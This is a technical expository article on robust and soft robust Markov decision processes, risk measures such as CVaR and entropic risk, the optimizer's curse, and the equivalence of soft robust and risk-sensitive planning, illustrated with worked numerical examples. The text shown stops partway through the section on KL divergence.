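# Soft robust Markov decision processes and risk-sensitive Bayesian reinforcement learning: pessimism when the model is uncertain

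## Acting on a model estimated from limited data

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices with partly random consequences. It underlies most work on planning and on reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards how to behave. The classical methods for solving an MDP assume that its probabilities are known. In practice someone has to estimate them, often from a fixed log of past decisions, so a plan that performs very well in the estimated model may do badly when a hospital or a delivery firm uses it.

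Researchers have found several ways to make planning cautious when the model may be wrong. Robust MDPs plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Soft robust MDPs let an imaginary adversary distort the model but penalize the distortion. Risk-sensitive Bayesian methods assign probabilities to the plausible models and give extra weight to those under which the plan does poorly. A cruder method, common in work with neural networks, subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce.

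### Markov decision processes

An MDP has a set of states and a set of actions. In each period the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It then moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and collects a reward r(s, a, s′). The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The full table of probabilities P is the transition model.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. It may use the whole history or only the current state, in which case it is stationary. Running a policy produces rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The return is random, and its average, the expected return R(π, P), depends on both the policy and the transition model P. The usual aim is to find the policy that maximizes this expected return.

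The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ], with the sum running over next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states, when the agent takes the best available action. The equation has exactly one solution, which a computer can find by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Choosing a maximising action in every state then gives a policy that is optimal even among policies that remember the past or randomise.

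The discussion below uses a three-state example adapted from Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). From Start, each of two actions leads to either Good or Bad, and the agent then returns to Start. The reward is 1 in Good and 0 in the other states. If an action reaches Good with probability q and the agent always takes it, the equation gives V(Start) = γq / (1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9 that is about 4.74q, so an action with q = 0.6 has a value of 2.84 and one with q = 0.4 has a value of 1.89. To choose the better action, the agent only needs to know which has the higher q.

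### Estimating the model, and doubting it

The simplest estimate of a transition probability is a frequency. If the data contain N(s, a) tries of action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) of them ended in s′, the estimated probability is N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a). Doing this for every state and action gives the nominal model, the single best guess. Six arrivals at Good in ten tries of an action give q = 0.6, and so do six hundred in a thousand, so the nominal model does not show how much data each estimate is based on. If an action was never tried in a state, the frequency is undefined. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) takes this lack of data as the starting point for offline reinforcement learning, the problem of learning a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction.

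A Bayesian captures how much data supports an estimate of q by holding a probability distribution over q. Suppose the prior is flat, so that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible before any data. After six successes and four failures, Bayes' rule gives a Beta distribution with parameters 7 and 5 (each count plus one). Its mean is 0.58, its standard deviation is 0.14, and the probability that q is below one half is 27%. After six hundred successes in a thousand tries, the standard deviation is 0.015. When an action can lead to more than two states, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one parameter per next state, and each observed transition adds one to the matching parameter. Together, the distributions for every state and action form a posterior over transition models.

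Counting fails when states are camera images or joint angles, because the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Designers commonly use an ensemble instead, training several neural networks on the same data from different random starting points and treating each as an equally probable draw from the posterior. The spread of the networks' predictions then measures the uncertainty about a given state and action. Ni and colleagues trained such an ensemble on a choice between two options, with data on only one of them, and the measured uncertainty was about ten times larger on the untried option, as it should be. But the networks' predictions can also agree where they are wrong, and Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, notes that uncertainty estimates from neural network models are often unreliable.

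Uncertainty about q differs from the randomness of the next step. The standard terms, set out in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), are epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and aleatory (or aleatoric) uncertainty, which comes from chance. For the action with six successes in ten tries, q might be 0.45 or 0.7. This uncertainty is epistemic, and another thousand tries would nearly remove it. The uncertainty about whether the next try will end in Bad is aleatory. Even an agent that knew q was exactly 0.6 would land in Bad four times in ten, and no amount of data would change that. Aleatory uncertainty may not matter to an agent that will run its policy thousands of times, since good and bad runs average out. An error in q does not average out, because it is the same on every run.

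That last remark assumes that one unknown model holds throughout. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call this the static case and contrast it with the resampled case, where a new model is drawn from the distribution at every step. Under the Beta posterior above, the probability of reaching Good twice in a row is 0.36 in the static case and 0.34 in the resampled case. The static probability is higher because, when q is fixed, an early success is evidence that q is high and so that further successes are likely. The difference is small here, but Benyamine and colleagues point out that which assumption is used can determine whether a planning problem is tractable.

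### The optimizer's curse

When we plan with the nominal model, its errors do not cancel out, even if they are as likely to be favourable as unfavourable. This problem is not specific to MDPs. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than that value, even if every estimate is unbiased.

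Their simplest case has three options, all truly worth zero, with independent normal estimates of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and on average gets nothing. With ten options the figure is 1.54. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a two-line proof of the general result. Write Vᵢ for the estimate of option i and μᵢ for its true value, let c be the option chosen and b the one that is truly best. Then

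V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b.

The left inequality holds because no option is truly better than b, and the right one holds because no estimate is higher than that of c. Since the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages at least zero.

The effect fades when the options' true values differ, because the chooser then tends to pick the option that is actually best. It fades more slowly than the original paper reported. For three options with true values spaced one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives an expected disappointment of 0.54, up from the 0.22 in the original.

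Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and compare the posterior means. This lowers estimates based on little evidence more than the others, which can change the choice. Suppose someone has tried one action from Start once, successfully, and the other 1,000 times, with 700 successes. The observed success rates are 1.0 and 0.70, which favour the action tried once. With a flat prior, the posterior means are 0.67 and 0.70, which favour the other action. Ben-Haim objects that this remedy needs probability distributions that the analyst may have no good way to choose. The same objection applies to every method that starts from a posterior.

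In an MDP the curse operates at every state, because the Bellman equation takes a maximum there and passes the result back to earlier states. Even in the three-state example, if both actions truly have q = 0.5 and the agent sees ten tries of each, the higher of the two frequencies averages 0.588. The computed value of Start therefore averages 2.79, while the policy earns 2.37. Similarly, *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) shows that at any finite sample size, the optimal value computed from the estimated model is not a dependable lower bound on what the resulting policy earns if one wants more than 75% confidence.

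Overestimated values distort the planner's choices as well as its forecasts. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, observe that they draw the agent towards the states where the model is most uncertain. They also prove that maximising the average return over a correct posterior removes the expected disappointment. Rigter describes the same problem in learned neural models, where policies exploit the model's errors. An agent that can still experiment will visit the overrated states and learn their true value, but one that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such correction before deployment.

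### Measuring risk

If we don't trust the model, we need a way to score a policy whose return is uncertain. A risk measure ρ does this by mapping the random return X to a single number, ρ(X). Here, higher values of both X and ρ(X) are better. Much of the literature measures losses instead, where lower values of both are better, so some formulas below differ in sign from their sources.

Four measures matter most. The running example has ten equally probable models and a policy whose expected return is 10 in eight of them, 5 in one and 0 in the last.

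| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[X] | 8.5 |
| Value at risk, VaR_α | the largest z for which P(X < z) ≤ α | 10 at α = 25% |
| Conditional value at risk, CVaR_α | the maximum over z of z − E[max(z − X, 0)] / α | 4 at α = 25% |
| Entropic risk | −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] | 7.9 at β = 0.1; 2.3 at β = 1 |

Value at risk is a quantile, a level that the return falls short of with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. This is not obvious from its formula, in which the maximising z is the value at risk. In the example, the worst quarter consists of the 0, the 5 and half a model's weight at 10, which average 4. At α = 1 CVaR equals the mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. These definitions follow *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*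 (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023). Lobo and colleagues use α for the confidence level instead, so their 95% is 5% here. Entropic risk weights every outcome instead of using a cut-off, with exponentially more weight on bad ones, and moves from the mean towards the worst case as β grows. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) traces its use in MDPs to Howard and Matheson in 1972.

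A weakness of value at risk is that it does not measure how bad the outcomes in the worst 25% are. If the 0 in the example were −1,000, value at risk would still be 10, because that outcome lies entirely within the worst 25%. CVaR, by contrast, would drop from 4 to −396.

Nearly all useful risk measures are monotone (a return that is at least as high in every case gets at least as high a score) and translation-invariant (a sure bonus of c raises the score by c). Such a measure is coherent if it also meets two conditions: scaling all returns by a positive factor scales the score by the same factor, and the score of a sum is at least the sum of the scores, so combining two risks never scores worse than holding them separately. The mean and CVaR are coherent, but value at risk fails the last condition. A convex risk measure is also monotone and translation-invariant, but it replaces the two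 coherence conditions with a weaker one: a weighted average of two returns must score at least as high as the same weighted average of their scores. (The name comes from the convention for losses; when higher is better, as here, the function is concave.) Entropic risk is convex but not coherent, because doubling all returns more than doubles its deduction for risk.

These risk measures can be applied to different random quantities X. Benyamine and colleagues use the expected return R(π, P) and let only P vary, so the measure responds to epistemic uncertainty, while the randomness of individual runs is averaged out. Hau and colleagues apply the same measures to the reward the agent actually collects in a known MDP, where all the risk is aleatory. Maximising "the CVaR of the return" can therefore mean solving different problems in different papers.

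### Soft robustness and conservatism

The term "soft robust" causes similar confusion because it names two ways of relaxing worst-case planning. Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, took it from robust optimisation. In their version, an adversary may replace the nominal model with any other model, but incurs a penalty that grows with the distance from the nominal model. Small changes therefore incur little penalty, while large ones rarely benefit the adversary. This version uses no probability distribution over models. Below, "soft robust MDP" means the version with this penalised adversary.

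Derman, Mann and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, had already used "soft-robust" for a different objective. They put a probability distribution on the set of plausible models and maximised the average return over it. Their motivating example is an agent choosing between founding a startup and teaching in a school. Planning for the worst case always picks the school, however likely the startup is to succeed. Maximising the average is risk-neutral, so it is soft only by comparison with planning for the worst case. Lobo and colleagues added risk aversion by scoring a policy as (1 − λ) times its mean return over the posterior plus λ times the CVaR of that return, with λ between 0 and 1. From here on, "soft-robust objective" will mean Lobo's score, with Derman's average as the case λ = 0.

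In all these settings, conservatism means accepting a lower estimated return so as to depend less on doubtful parts of the model. Ni and colleagues use "explicit conservatism" more narrowly, to mean pessimism that a designer deliberately adds to learning from a fixed dataset.

Suppose the first action at Start has succeeded in its only try and the second has succeeded in 650 of 1,000. The posterior means of q are then 0.667 and 0.650, so an agent that maximises the mean takes the first action, for an estimated return of 3.16 against 3.08. An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% compares the average of q over the worst tenth of each posterior, which is 0.21 for the first action and 0.62 for the second, so it takes the second. It gives up 0.08 of estimated return and avoids a large possible loss, but it also passes over an action that, on the same posterior, has a 58% chance of being the better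 one.

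## Robust MDPs: planning for the worst model in a set

To average over the worst tenth of a posterior, a planner needs a probability for every plausible model. A robust MDP needs only the models. The planner fixes an ambiguity set 𝒫, which holds the transition models it treats as possible, and looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over P ∈ 𝒫 of R(π, P).

The inner minimum is the lowest expected return that the policy earns under any model in the set. If the true model is in the set, the policy's expected return is at least that high. The objective does not account for how probable each model is or how the policy performs under the other models. It is also risk-neutral towards aleatory uncertainty.

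Suppose that in the three-state example we estimate from the data that q is between 0.3 and 0.9 for the first action and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the second. At the midpoints, the first action has the higher return, 2.84 against 2.61. In the worst cases, the returns are 1.42 for the first action and 2.37 for the second, so a robust planner chooses the second.

Researchers often describe the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary who knows the policy then picks the model. The adversary may pick any model in 𝒫 without penalty but none outside it, whereas a soft robust MDP penalizes the adversary for the model's distance from the nominal model.

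Satia and Lave studied such problems in 1973. The modern theory dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve them for one class of sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem extended the results to a wider class in 2013. Applications since then include medical decisions, hospital operations and energy systems (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*).

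### Why arbitrary sets are hard

For a general set 𝒫, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. It remains NP-hard even when the policy is fixed and the only task is to find its worst model. Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors. The argument starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a tour that visits every node once and returns to the start.

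The proof turns each of the network's n nodes into a state with a single action, so the agent has nothing to decide. It earns 1 whenever it is at the starting node. The set 𝒫 contains every transition table that uses only the network's links and in which the probabilities flowing into each state sum to one, as those flowing out always do. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the start, but under the inflow condition the agent gets back in at most n steps on average. The worst-case return therefore cannot fall below 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals that value only if the adversary can send the agent through all n nodes before it comes back. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether the network has such a tour. The inflow condition makes the problem hard because it ties the probabilities in each state to those in all the others.

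With general sets, the best policy may also need to remember the past, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. Suppose the three-state example has two possible models. In one, the first action always leads to Good and the second always to Bad, and in the other the actions are swapped. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses between the actions by coin toss at every visit to Start and has an expected return of 2.37. A policy with memory can toss the coin only on the first visit, see where the action leads, and reach Good on every later visit, for an expected return of 4.29 under either model.

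### Rectangularity and the robust Bellman equation

Restricting the set avoids this problem. An ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can pick the next-state distribution for each state and action separately from a set 𝒫(s, a). It is s-rectangular if the adversary picks separately for each state, but its picks for different actions in the same state may depend on one another. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

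With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the Bellman equation needs only one change, a minimum inside the maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ min over p ∈ 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

The right-hand side is the robust Bellman operator. As with the ordinary equation, applying it repeatedly from any starting guess leads to the solution.

One such backup shows what the inner minimum does. Suppose an action has three possible next states, with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the nominal average is 6.8. Let 𝒫(s, a) be the L1 ball of radius 0.2, the set of all distributions whose absolute differences from the nominal probabilities add up to at most 0.2. Moving probability from one state to another counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives, so the adversary can move 0.1. Moving it from the best state to the worst lowers the average most. The probabilities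 become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the average drops to 5.8. In general, the loss is half the radius times the gap between the best and worst values, until the best state's probability reaches zero. After that, the adversary moves probability from the next best state. At a radius of 1.2, it would move all 0.5 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one, leaving an average of 1.2.

For an s-rectangular set the adversary's picks for the different actions interact, so the agent may gain by mixing actions. The maximum then runs over probability distributions d on the actions, and the minimum over the joint choices 𝒫(s) for all actions in that state:

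V(s) = max over d of min over P ∈ 𝒫(s) of Σₐ d(a) Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ].

This version needs one more condition before its solution gives the best policy of any kind. The set must be convex, so that it contains every mixture of its members. Given that condition, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, but it may have to randomise. An (s,a)-rectangular set need not be convex, and it always has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. (Both results assume that the set is closed.)

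The example with two models shows how much depends on these conditions. Uncertainty enters only at Start, so the pair of models is already s-rectangular, but it is not convex. Enlarging the set to satisfy each condition lowers the return that the agent can guarantee:

| Models in the set | Best guaranteed return | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the two models | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then use what it revealed |
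| The two models and all their mixtures (convex, s-rectangular) | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| Each action separately may lead to Good or Bad ((s,a)-rectangular) | 0 | Any |

In the middle row, the adversary can choose an even mixture of the two original models, under which both actions lead to Good half the time and there is nothing to learn. In the last row, it can make both actions lead to Bad, which happens in neither original model.

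Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets the adversary choose a distribution in each state freely. Ordinary MDPs are easy because the agent can choose its actions in the same way. Once the agent has fixed a stationary policy, the adversary therefore faces an MDP in which its actions are the distributions it may pick in each state and its goal is to make the agent's return low. Grand-Clément, whose November 2026 notes develop the theory from convex optimisation and game theory, also shows that the order of play does not matter for convex s-rectangular sets. The agent can guarantee as much by committing first as it would get if the adversary committed first. Any optimal robust policy is then an ordinary optimal policy for one particular worst-case model. Grand-Clément proves this in the usual way and adds two new proofs from fixed-point theorems, which Nash used to show that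 games have equilibria.

For a closed convex set of transition models, the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. The problem is much easier when the transition model is known and only the rewards are uncertain. The return is then linear in the rewards, and stationary policies suffice for any closed and bounded set of rewards.

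Planning with s-rectangular sets has been computationally demanding, since each backup requires solving a game in which the agent chooses a mixture of actions and the adversary jointly chooses the distributions for all actions. Ho and colleagues reduce this game to a series of simpler problems for sets in which the adversary has a budget per state. The distances between its chosen distributions and the nominal ones, summed over actions, cannot exceed that budget.

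Suppose a state has two copies of the action from the backup above, each with a nominal average of 6.8, and the adversary has an L1 budget of 0.2 to share between them. The method starts with a guess for the state's value, say 6.5, and finds the smallest distortion that would bring each action's average down to 6.5. This is 0.06 per action, or 0.12 in total, which is less than the budget. The adversary can therefore push the value lower, so the next guess should be lower. At 6.3 the distortions total exactly 0.2, so 6.3 is the state's value. The agent achieves it by choosing each action half the time, so that a distortion to either action affects the agent only half the time. A deterministic choice would guarantee only 5.8.

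The comparison slightly favors the shared budget, because a joint region of equal statistical confidence needs a budget above 0.2. But that budget need never exceed 0.4, the sum of the separate radii, and even at 0.4 the mixed policy would guarantee 5.8. In this sense, s-rectangular sets are less conservative. For several common distance measures, Ho and colleagues solve such problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than an ordinary MDP. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to prefer (s,a)-rectangular sets, but a clinic may still prefer them because it does not want a policy that chooses treatments at random.

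### Building the set from data

The usual recipe centres the set on the nominal model and picks a radius large enough to contain the truth with high probability. For frequencies based on n observations of an action with k possible next states, an inequality due to Weissman and colleagues guarantees that the L1 error is below

√( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵏ − 2) / δ ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. For three next states, 100 observations and δ = 5%, the radius is 0.31. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so 400 observations halve it and 10,000 bring it down to 0.03. An action with little data gets a wide ball and a heavy deduction, while a thoroughly tested one is treated almost as if the planner knew its probabilities.

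A Bayesian can use the posterior instead. Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, centre an L1 ball on the mean of a Dirichlet posterior. They show that the posterior variance of each transition probability, divided by its mean, is at most 1/n, which gives the same square-root rate for the spread. Their algorithm keeps the radius fixed as data arrive. Russel and Petrik (2019) had instead chosen the smallest radius at which the ball holds the required share of the posterior probability, which gives their Bayesian credible region (BCR).

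Suppose the posterior for the backup example is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 50, 30 and 20, which corresponds to about a hundred observations. The smallest L1 ball that contains 95% of the posterior probability has a radius of about 0.21. This radius is a third smaller than the one from the inequality, which has to hold for every possible true distribution.

Even the credible region is larger than necessary if the aim is a percentile guarantee, a return that the policy will reach with probability 95%. Let z be the worst-case return that the robust planner computes. If the true model is in the set, the policy earns at least z, so the probability of earning at least z is at least the probability that the set contains the true model. It can be higher, because the policy may also earn at least z when the true model lies outside the set, for example if it sends the agent to the best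 state more often than any model in the set does. A 95% region guards against errors in every direction, including those that raise the return.

In the backup example, errors in the transition probabilities matter only in the direction that lowers the weighted average of 10, 6 and 0. Under the Dirichlet posterior, this average has a standard deviation of 0.38 and about a 95% probability of being above 6.2. An L1 ball of radius 0.13 is large enough to give a worst case of 6.2, though it contains only about two thirds of the posterior.

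| How the planner sets the radius (about 100 observations, 95%) | Radius | Robust average |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | 0.31 | 5.3 |
| Smallest credible ball | 0.21 | 5.7 |
| Smallest ball that gives the percentile guarantee for these values | 0.13 | 6.2 |

The smallest ball depends on the values of the next states, but finding those values requires solving the planning problem that the set is meant to define. Russel and Petrik's second method, RSVF, therefore works iteratively. It solves the problem, adjusts the set so that the guarantee holds for the resulting value function, and repeats until the set covers every value function found so far. Derman and colleagues acknowledge that this gives tighter sets, but object to the amount of computation it needs and to its reliance on a fixed batch of data from one unchanging model.

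The gap widens as the problem grows. To cover all states and actions at once with probability 1 − δ, the standard approach divides δ by the number of state-action pairs. With a hundred pairs, each credible ball must hold 99.95% of its posterior instead of 95%. The radius in the example then rises from 0.21 to about 0.35, and the robust average falls to 5.0. Lobo and colleagues, citing Russel and Petrik's results, consider this a main reason robust policies built from confidence regions are too conservative in practice.

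### The pessimism that rectangularity adds

The rectangular shape of the set is a second source of pessimism, and a better radius does not remove it. Rectangularity lets the adversary choose a distribution in each state independently, so it picks the worst one everywhere. Derman and colleagues illustrate this with a chess player who has some idea of how the opponent plays. A rectangular planner prepares for the worst reply in each position separately, although no single opponent would make all of those replies in one game.

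If a plan passes through ten stages, each with an estimated payoff of 6.8 and an independent posterior standard deviation of 0.38, a planner that takes the 5% quantile at every stage deducts about 6.2 from the total of 68. The 5% quantile of the total is only about 2.0 below 68, because the errors partly cancel. Rectangular deductions grow in proportion to the number of stages, while the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of that number.

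Errors can also be linked so that their worst cases cannot occur together. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a single unknown probability p, anywhere between 0 and 1, affects two states. The agent is equally likely to start in either state, and the discount factor is zero, so only the first reward counts. In the first state, one action gives an average reward of 1 − p and the other gives −1. In the second state, one action gives 0 and the other gives 2p − 1. The worst values are p = 1 in the first state and p = 0 in the second. A rectangular set allows both at once, so the agent can guarantee an average reward of only 0. If p must be the same in both states, the agent can guarantee 0.25 by taking the first action in the first state and choosing between the two actions with equal probability in the second.

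The guarantee is better without rectangularity, but the best policy in the second state now depends on where the agent might have started. An agent certain to start there should take the safe action every time, since the adversary no longer has to compromise.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed a repair in 2012, called "lightning does not strike twice", that limits how many times the system may depart from its nominal probabilities. The planner can track this limit by adding the number of remaining departures to the state. At each step the adversary either leaves the nominal model in place or uses one departure to distort it. If each of ten stages can lose at most 1, a rectangular planner deducts 10, while a planner that allows two departures deducts 2.

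Their k-rectangular sets, from 2016, generalise the idea. The adversary's choices in some states may narrow its options in the others, but only to one of at most k possible sets, and the planner tracks which set applies. Both fixes enlarge the state space, so k must be moderate. They also require a judgement about how errors in different states are related, which transition counts alone do not supply.

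In another approach, every transition distribution is a known mixture of a few unknown distributions, which states can share. Grand-Clément used ChatGPT to find a proof that evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single shared distribution. The problem becomes easy if rewards do not depend on the next state, but then the same version of a shared distribution is worst for every state that uses it, so linking the states does not constrain the adversary. Linked uncertainty reduces pessimism only when the worst case differs between the states that share a distribution, and the computation tends to be hard in those cases.

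Rectangularity has another drawback when one unknown model holds throughout, which is the static case from the first section. For a convex s-rectangular set, an adversary who may change the model at every step can do no more harm than one who must fix it at the start. The robust planner therefore acts as if past observations gave no information about the future. Lobo and colleagues use the example of chemotherapy, where a patient's current condition reveals something about how they respond to the drug. A doctor can use this information to set the next dose, but only if the response is a lasting trait of the patient. A planner who assumes that the patient model may change at every step cannot use this information.

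### Choosing among policies that tie in the worst case

Several policies can share the best worst-case return and still differ greatly under every other model. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example. The agent starts in a state with reward 0 and tries to reach one with reward 1. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is unknown but lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is 0, so neither action works and every policy has a return of 0. The two actions are therefore equally good under the max-min objective, although the second is better for every positive ξ.

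Abate and colleagues propose using dominance to break ties between optimal robust policies. One policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. For s-rectangular sets, they prove that some policy is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and that if only one policy is optimal in the worst case, it is best-effort.

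The algorithm first finds all optimal robust policies. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable model in the set. If a tie remains, it compares how quickly the return rises as the model moves away from the worst case, and how quickly it falls as the model moves away from the best.

They tested the first tie-breaking step on slippery grids, using PRISM, a standard program for analysing MDPs. For each direction the agent had two ways to move, one with a fixed probability p of slipping and one whose probability of slipping could lie anywhere between a lower value q and p. The two are equally good in the worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM's choice depended largely on the order in which the file listed the actions. PRISM chose the better action in 21% to 23% of states when it was listed second, and in 85% to 90% when it was listed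 first. Adding the best-case step raised the share to 100% in every run. The step roughly doubled the running time on grids of 100 states, from 2 to 4 seconds, and added about a tenth on grids of 10,000 states.

The improvement doesn't lower the worst-case value and takes little extra computation, so there is little reason not to use it. However, it only helps when policies tie exactly in the worst case. The grids contained such ties by design, but a set estimated from data will often separate two policies by a small margin. A policy that guarantees 2.37 is then chosen over one that guarantees 2.36, even if the second earns twice as much under the nominal model. Abate and colleagues leave these near-ties to future work. Best-effort reasoning also cannot rank two policies when each is better under some models, because that requires deciding how much weight those models deserve.

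## Soft robust MDPs and their equivalence to risk-sensitive MDPs

An ordinary robust MDP includes every model in the ambiguity set at full weight and excludes all others, even those just outside the boundary. The soft robust MDP of Zhang and colleagues replaces this cutoff with a penalty that can rise gradually.

### The penalised adversary

Each time the agent takes action a in state s, the adversary picks a distribution P̂(s, a) for the next state. It may pick any distribution at all, but a penalty D(P̂(s, a), P(s, a)), which depends on how far the choice lies from the nominal P(s, a), is added to the total it is trying to minimise. The agent solves

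max over π of min over P̂ of E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ D(P̂(sₜ, aₜ), P(sₜ, aₜ)) ) ],

where the states follow P̂. (Rewards here depend only on the state and action, and the extra γ discounts the penalty to match the next state.) The agent never collects the penalty. Its only role is to make a distortion unprofitable for the adversary unless it lowers the expected return by more than it costs.

Suppose D is zero when P̂(s, a) is within distance ε of P(s, a), and infinite otherwise. The adversary can then move freely within that distance but never beyond it, which gives the ordinary robust MDP with an (s,a)-rectangular set. Other penalties remove the boundary, which helps when nobody knows where to set it. They keep rectangularity and the resulting pessimism, because the adversary is still penalized separately for each state and action.

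Because the soft robust value is a minimum over all models, the policy's expected return under any true model is at least this value minus the expected discounted penalty for that model. With a finite penalty, this guarantee weakens gradually as the true model gets further from the nominal model, whereas a hard uncertainty set gives the same lower bound for every model in the set and no guarantee outside it.

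### Risk measures as penalised worst cases

The link to risk aversion comes from a theorem about convex risk measures that Föllmer and Schied published in 2002. Take a finite set of next states with values V(s′). With the convention that higher scores are better, ρ is a convex risk measure exactly when some penalty D gives

ρ(V) = min over p of { Σ p(s′)V(s′) + D(p) },

where p runs over all probability distributions on the next states. This is the dual representation of ρ. The penalty can be recovered from the risk measure, as the largest value of ρ(V) − Σ p(s′)V(s′) over all V.

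Such a minimum is a convex risk measure because raising the values raises every term in it, adding c to every value adds c to every term, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The converse holds because a concave function is the minimum of its tangent planes. Monotonicity makes the slopes of each plane nonnegative, and translation invariance makes them sum to one, so they form a probability distribution p. The height of the plane at V = 0 is D(p).

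For a coherent risk measure, the penalty is either zero or infinite, so the minimum runs over a fixed set of distributions, known as the risk envelope. Grand-Clément gives the envelope for CVaR at level α as the set of distributions that assign each outcome at most 1/α times its nominal probability. In the backup example, with values 10, 6 and 0 and nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, CVaR at 50% lets the adversary at most double any probability. The adversary puts 0.4 on the worst state and 0.6 on the middle one, for an average of 3.6, which is also the average over the worst half of the nominal outcomes.

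### The equivalence theorem

Zhang and colleagues define a risk-sensitive MDP by changing the Bellman equation in one place:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ ρ(P(s, a), V) ].

ρ(P(s, a), V) is the risk measure of V(s′) when the next state s′ follows the nominal model. This problem has no adversary, and the agent trusts the nominal probabilities but is averse to the randomness of the next state. By the theorem, if D is the penalty in the dual representation of ρ, each stationary policy has the same value in this problem as in the soft robust MDP. The optimal values are also equal, and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state is optimal in both.

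The proof begins with a finite number of periods. Suppose the two problems agree when h periods remain, with value Vₕ, and add one more period at the start. The adversary's first choice affects only the first penalty and the state in which the agent lands. From there, the agent faces the h-period problem. Taking action a is therefore worth

r(s, a) + γ min over p of { Σ p(s′)Vₕ(s′) + D(p, P(s, a)) }.

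The minimum equals ρ(P(s, a), Vₕ) by the dual representation, so each additional period applies the risk-sensitive Bellman equation once. The agent has to commit to a whole policy before the adversary moves, but this does not make it worse off, because the best policy for the remaining periods is the same whatever the adversary did in the first period.

The last step is to let the number of periods, h, grow. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, stopping after h periods changes the soft robust value by at most about γʰ/(1 − γ), which goes to zero. Because ρ is monotone and translation-invariant, each application of the risk-sensitive equation multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution, and the soft robust value converges to it. As in a rectangular robust MDP, the adversary gains nothing by varying its model over time.

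The theorem shows that a soft robust agent, which doubts its probabilities because of epistemic uncertainty, takes the same actions as a risk-sensitive agent, which accepts its probabilities but dislikes aleatory uncertainty. An observer therefore couldn't tell the two apart from their actions alone. A designer can justify the policy in whichever way suits the problem and compute it from the risk-sensitive equation, which is simpler because it has no inner minimisation over models.

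### KL divergence and entropic risk

The most useful penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p, p₀) = Σ p(s′) log( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ). It is zero when p equals p₀ and positive otherwise. Let p₀ be the nominal distribution and set D(p, p₀) = KL(p, p₀)/β, so that a larger β makes distortions cheaper. Define

Z = Σ p₀(s′) exp(−βV(s′)) and p\*(s′) = p₀(s′) exp(−βV(s′)) / Z.

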